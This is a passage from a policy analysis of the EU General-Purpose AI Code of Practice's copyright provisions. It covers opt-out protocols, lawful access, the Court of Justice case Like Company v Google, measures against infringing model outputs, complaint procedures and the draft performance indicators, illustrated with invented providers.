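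The final Code dropped even the third draft's modest check on third-party datasets. It stated only that copyright law still applied to material that others had crawled. A provider that buys a dataset therefore makes no specific commitment under the Code to investigate where the data came from, although it can still be liable for using it.

### The search for agreed opt-out protocols

In the final Code, a notice in a song's metadata matters only if a standards organisation has adopted the protocol it uses, or if that protocol is widely adopted and has gained general agreement in an EU-level process. The Commission thus regained a role similar to its role in the first draft.

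The European Commission began by consulting on protocols for opting out of text and data mining. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* reports that the Commission planned to discuss possible protocols with stakeholders, publish a list of those they agreed on and review it at least every two years. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*, the consultation closed on 23 January 2026, two weeks later than planned. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* names four candidate protocols, including TDMRep, which was designed specifically for text and data mining opt-outs, and C2PA, a broader initiative that also offers opt-outs.

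Boniface de Champris of the trade association CCIA Europe wrote in *Copyright & AI* (2026) that stakeholders disagreed at the first workshop in June and that the Commission then delayed the second. De Champris considered none of the seven solutions under discussion fit for purpose, and argued that metadata in individual files is easy to alter, often gets stripped out and does not reliably show who owns a work. These are good reasons not to rely on metadata alone, but they do not justify ignoring a notice that a provider can read. De Champris also complained that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, so CCIA had its own reasons to criticize the process.

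In a reply to the European Parliament in July, the European Commission (2026) described the work as still under way. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) noted that there was still "no agreed standard" and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, was responding to a wider Commission consultation on copyright that included the use of protected works in AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

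*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal would let a website opt out of training by several companies without naming each crawler, but the record company would still depend on the blog's owner to use it.

### The Court of Justice and lawful access

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on what lawful access or a valid opt-out means for AI training. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher whose articles were allegedly used to train Google's Gemini chatbot and in its answers. In an opinion of 3 November 2026, summarised in the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that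 Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He nevertheless took the view that the TDM exception generally covers training.

Szpunar's view of lawful access is closer to the final Code than to Measure 2.4. Cornelißen reports that, in Szpunar's view, providers must not circumvent technical protection or use obviously illegal sources, such as piracy sites and shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and papers). This is close to COMMUNIA's argument that access is lawful if it does not involve illegal means. Szpunar's restriction would also apply to pirated books that a provider downloaded through BitTorrent, which the Code's rules on crawling do not cover.

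The opinion is more favourable to rightsholders on opt-outs than the Code is. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a valid method but thought a reservation in a website's terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. By the same reasoning, a notice in a song's metadata might count before anyone adds its format to an official list.

The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) does not bind the Court, and it describes some of its views on hypothetical matters, including training, as provisional. The judges have begun deliberating but have not set a date for the judgment.

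## Copyright: infringing outputs, complaints and the performance indicators

A model can generate infringing text, images or music even if its provider copied all the training data lawfully. Suppose a news site never opts out of TDM, and Fenmark trains Larkspur on the site's articles. The TDM exception covers that copying, but it would not cover a whole article that Larkspur reproduced for a user, because the exception is only for copies made for mining.

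A model can reproduce passages from its training data because training adjusts it to predict that data. If a passage appears many times, as the lyrics of a famous song might, the model can learn it almost word for word. A user who types the first line may then get the rest.

### From contracts to overfitting

Sub-Measure 3.3 of the first draft required providers to take "reasonable downstream copyright measures" against infringing output. It encouraged them to avoid overfitting and to supply a model to another company only if that company promised to take appropriate measures against repeatedly generating copies or recognisably similar versions of protected works. SMEs were exempt from the whole Sub-Measure.

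The European Commission's second draft dropped the contractual promise. COMMUNIA had objected that downstream companies could keep such a promise only by filtering their systems' outputs. Under the new Measure 2.9, providers of generative models would instead make best efforts to prevent overfitting, whether they used the model in their own products or supplied it to others. Under Measure 2.10, they would ban copyright-infringing uses in their acceptable use policy or terms and conditions. Neither Measure exempted SMEs, so the second draft was stricter with small companies than the first on this point.

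### The objections to Measures 2.9 and 2.10

COMMUNIA wanted both Measures deleted, mainly because it read Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act as covering infringement in training but not in outputs. The wording doesn't support this reading well. It requires providers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, "and in particular" with opt-outs, which singles out opt-outs without limiting the duty to them.

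The argument is stronger in a narrower form, which is that a provider's policy concerns the provider's own compliance, and if a customer's chatbot outputs an article's text, the customer or the user may be the infringer. EU law has not settled who is responsible. In *Like Company v Google*, Szpunar had to consider whether a chatbot's answer can itself be a reproduction of a press article and whether the chatbot's provider is the one using the article.

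COMMUNIA also noted that similar output is not always infringing. Copyright does not protect an artist's style, two people can independently create similar works, and exceptions allow quotation, caricature, parody and pastiche. Measure 2.9 aimed to prevent "copyright infringing output that is identical or recognisably similar to protected works". COMMUNIA found it unclear whether this covered only similar output that infringes or treated all similar output as infringing. The first reading is more natural, since the word "infringing" would otherwise be redundant. Still, a provider that trains a model not to reproduce a poem can't know whether a future user's copying would be lawful quotation or infringement.

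*From Upload to Output Filters?* (De Cock, 2025) made a broader case against Measure 2.9. De Cock, a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profits, argued that providers could read the Measure as requiring an output filter, which would block lawful parody because software cannot judge context. But the Measure concerned how providers trained their models and did not mention filters. COMMUNIA, which also opposed it, accepted that model-level measures carry less risk for users than filters in the finished system.

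De Cock also argued that chatbot answers are private and infringe only if the user shares them. This is too simple, as De Cock partly acknowledged, because rightsholders control reproduction as well as publication, and only some private copying is lawful.

The term "overfitting" was also a problem. De Cock pointed out that a company may deliberately train a model to repeat its own technical manuals, and participants at the working group's January meeting said that some models need overfitting to work as intended. Engineers usually call a model overfitted when it does well on its training data but badly on new data, yet a model that handles new text very well can still reproduce a famous song. A provider could therefore have shown that its model was not overfitted in the usual sense without showing that it didn't reproduce protected works.

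The most convincing objection was to Measure 2.10. COMMUNIA complained that the Measure wrongly assumed every signatory could restrict use through an acceptable use policy. A company that publishes a model's weights can't supervise how others use them, and a licence that forbids particular uses no longer counts as open source. The draft exempted most open-source providers from documentation duties but made no allowance for them in this Measure.

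### The case for acting on outputs

Opt-outs and lawful access cannot prevent the problem in the Larkspur example, where Fenmark obtained the articles lawfully. Fenmark is also in the best position to reduce the risk, because it can remove duplicates from the data before training and test whether the model recites protected works. A small company that builds an app on Larkspur usually can't remove the duplicates and may not know which works to test for.

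Some critics of strict copyright rules for AI also accept that outputs matter. Bruegel's *The European Union is continuing to unnecessarily restrict access to copyright-protected content* (2025) opposed much of the third draft's copyright section but agreed that models should not directly reproduce protected content. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argued that training is not necessarily the most effective stage for protecting rightsholders, because copyright also applies to what a system generates. Meta funded that policy brief and De Cock coordinated it. Courts could protect rightsholders at the output stage without a Code, but anyone who cites that protection to argue for lighter rules on training has a reason to want providers to prevent infringing outputs.

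On balance, the chairs were right to include outputs, but the commitment should have been to prevent infringing reproduction. That would have addressed the harm directly and allowed companies to train models on their own manuals.

### The policy, its publication and complaints

Measure 2.1 required providers to apply their internal copyright policy until they definitively withdrew the model from the EU market. COMMUNIA warned that this might be unworkable for open-source models, which others can copy and redistribute. If Fenmark stopped offering such a model, it could not recall the existing copies.

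Under Measure 2.2, providers would publish a summary of their copyright policy, subject to protection for trade secrets. The first draft had required them to publish only how they complied with opt-outs.

Measure 2.8 kept that requirement. At a minimum, providers would publish the names of all crawlers that collected training data for them and the robots.txt features relevant to opting out. The second draft extended this to crawlers that others operated on a provider's behalf and suggested a web feed to alert rightsholders to changes. It dropped the first draft's requirements to cover the features in use at the time of crawling and to publish in a language understood by as many EU citizens as possible.

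This Measure partly made up for the secrecy of Table 1. A newspaper that suspected Fenmark of copying its site could have found the name "FenBot" on Fenmark's website and searched its own server records for it.

The first draft had only encouraged providers to have a contact point and a complaints procedure. Measure 2.11 of the second draft required every signatory to have a contact point and all except SMEs to have an electronic complaints channel. Complaints had to concern the unauthorised use of specific works in training and be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". Providers could take measures against people who frequently submitted manifestly unfounded complaints.

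A photographer whose pictures appeared on hundreds of other people's websites would have struggled to substantiate a complaint, because knowing the crawler's name would not show which pictures the crawler had copied. The Measure also did not specify what a provider had to do if a complaint was justified. NEMO's *Second draft of AI Code of Practice* reports that Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, criticised the lack of plans for removing infringing content from datasets.

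### The sixteen performance indicators

Commitment 1 had no KPIs, although Table 1 already worked as a checklist for documentation. The copyright Commitment had these 16:

| KPI | Evidence required | SMEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Copyright policy in a single approved document | Included |
| 2.1.2 | Record of changes to the policy | Included |
| 2.1.3 | Identification of the unit or people responsible | Exempt |
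| 2.2.1 | Summary of the policy on the provider's website | Included |
| 2.3.1 | Record of assurances about third-party datasets | Included |
| 2.3.2 | Record of the provider's own copyright assessments | Exempt |
| 2.4.1 | Record of measures to ensure lawful access | Exempt |
| 2.5.1 | List of piracy sites excluded from crawling | Exempt |
| 2.6.1 | Names of new or modified crawlers, and each crawler's purpose, in the policy | Included |
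| 2.7.1 | List in the policy of other opt-out methods honoured, and since when | Included |
| 2.7.2 | Record of standard-setting meetings attended | Exempt |
| 2.8.1 | Information on opt-out compliance on the website | Included |
| 2.9.1 | Record in the policy of measures to avoid overfitting | Exempt |
| 2.10.1 | Ban on infringing uses in the terms or equivalent | Included |
| 2.11.1 | A contact point, with published details | Included |
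| 2.11.2 | Complaints process in the policy, and a notice on the website | Exempt |

Every KPI required a document, a named unit or person, or a published notice. The chairs wrote in their opening statement that some of the draft's KPIs were quantitative, but none of these set a numerical threshold. A provider could satisfy KPI 2.7.2 with an empty list because attending standard-setting meetings was voluntary.

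KPI 2.9.1 shows the weakness of this approach. Suppose Fenmark writes in its policy that it removed duplicate documents and stopped training early, but Larkspur still recites the lyrics of hundreds of songs on request. Fenmark has satisfied the KPI because it documented its precautions. It might still have broken Measure 2.9 if those precautions fell short of best efforts, but the KPI would not help the AI Office find out.

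The draft could have included an indicator that measured results. Fenmark could have prompted Larkspur with the openings of 10,000 passages from its training data and reported how often the model continued them word for word. The figure would have included some lawful matches, such as poems out of copyright, and missed close paraphrases. A fixed pass mark would therefore have been hard to justify, but the AI Office would have learned more from the result of a common test than from a list of precautions.

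According to NEMO, Culture Action Europe similarly argued that the KPIs focused on formalities instead of outcomes. The KPIs were only preliminary, however.

### What a small provider had to show

Quillby, a second invented provider, has 20 employees. It would have to satisfy nine KPIs, while Fenmark, a large company, would have to satisfy all 16. Quillby would need a written policy with a record of changes, a public summary, any assurances from dataset suppliers, its crawler and opt-out information, suitable terms of use and a contact point.

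Quillby would still have had to put someone in charge of the policy, avoid piracy sites and make best efforts to prevent overfitting, but no KPI would have required it to produce evidence that it had done so. Some of these exemptions would have saved it little work. A crawler needs a list of piracy sites to skip them, so Quillby could have kept a copy as evidence.

Measure 2.1 of the second draft required every signatory to have a copyright policy, and the KPIs for the policy document and its changes also applied to every signatory. Only Measure 2.11 exempted SMEs outright, and only from its complaints-channel requirement. Rightsholders nonetheless complained in their January 2025 letter that company size should not excuse anyone from the duty to have a copyright policy.

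Copyright law has no exemption for small companies, as rightsholders said, and the draft did not create one. The AI Act also expects KPIs to reflect providers' size. A stronger criticism is that company size is a poor guide to how much a provider copies. An SME with 200 employees can train on billions of documents, and the draft would have required no record of how it had secured lawful access to them.

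### Records that stayed inside the company

COMMUNIA wanted providers to publish the names of their crawlers, as well as their lists of excluded piracy sites and recognised opt-out methods. Under the KPIs, those lists would stay in internal records.

The case for publication is strongest for opt-out methods, because a record company choosing how to mark its files needs to know which methods providers recognise. Measure 2.8 already required "adequate information" on opt-out compliance, but the minimum content it specified covered only crawlers and robots.txt. Publishing the piracy list would have let rightsholders point out missing sites. It might also have helped people find pirated works, though the draft covered only sites already widely known.

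COMMUNIA also noticed that KPI 2.6.1 did not match Measure 2.8. The KPI required the internal policy to name only "new or modified" crawlers, while the Measure required the names of all crawlers to be public. This was probably a drafting mistake, and it would have done limited harm because the names would have been public anyway. However, only the KPI covered each crawler's purpose, which a publisher would want to know before blocking it.

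Providers had the opposite concern. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to having to prove compliance proactively. The objection was reasonable for checks on datasets, but most of the KPIs did little more than record policies and procedures. The paper also called for Measures and KPIs to be more "outcome oriented", mainly in the part on systemic risk. Microsoft used the term to mean more freedom to choose methods, whereas Culture Action Europe wanted evidence of results.

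### What became of these provisions

| Second draft | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Internal policy | Kept | Kept |
| 2.2 Public summary | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| 2.8 Published opt-out information | Reasonable measures to let rightsholders obtain it | Publication and automatic notice of updates |
| 2.9 Best efforts against overfitting | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Technical safeguards against infringing reproduction of training content |
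| 2.10 Ban on infringing uses | Kept, except for open-source models | Kept, with a notice to users instead for open-source models |
| 2.11 Complaints about training on a work | Complaints about breaches of the copyright section | Same scope, with a duty to act on complaints |
| 16 KPIs | None | None |

The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft. In the European Commission's third draft, they removed the KPIs from the whole Code and told participants not to expect them in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, but the copyright section gained no such commitment. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the section incorporated a few KPIs, such as the single policy document, while others were dropped. The dropped KPIs included the records on lawful access and overfitting.

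The AI Office therefore has no standard list of copyright records to request from signatories. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

The third draft made publishing a summary of the copyright policy optional and let providers choose how to inform rightsholders about their crawlers. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) saw this as a sign of the providers' bargaining power, since a voluntary code can go only as far as they are willing to sign. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) complained that the final text had dropped all public disclosure commitments. This is wrong about crawlers, because signatories to the text by Peukert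 and Castets-Renard commit to "making public such information" and to providing automatic notice of changes. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed this commitment with signatories on 17 July 2026.

**Complaints.** The third draft dropped the SME exemption but let rightsholders complain only that a provider had broken its commitments under the copyright section. The Swedish rightsholder group Rättighetsalliansen criticised this restriction in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*. Under Measure 2.11, a novelist whose book Fenmark downloaded through a file-sharing network could have complained about the use of the book. Under the final Code, the novelist would struggle to identify a broken commitment, because the rules on access cover only web crawling. For complaints within its scope, the final Code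 is stronger than the second draft, since signatories must normally act on them diligently and within a reasonable time.

The third draft replaced "overfitting" with "memorisation", which described the problem better. But the draft required only reasonable efforts and covered only models that "repeatedly" produced infringing output. According to COMMUNIA, the chairs later reconsidered the word "memorisation" because it is a technical term with no legal definition.

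The final Code instead requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent a model from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". This wording makes clear that the requirement does not target lawful quotation and parody. Providers can choose their methods, including the kind of output filter De Cock feared, even though Measure 2.9 had addressed only training.

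In 2026, signatories compared their methods for protecting copyright at the second meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which the Commission convenes to discuss how they apply the Code. Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* reports that they discussed safeguards in data selection, training and deployment. One approach combined training on licensed works with a system that looks for similarities between outputs and their sources, partly so that creators can be paid. The signatories also discussed how to make complaint handling accessible and prompt.
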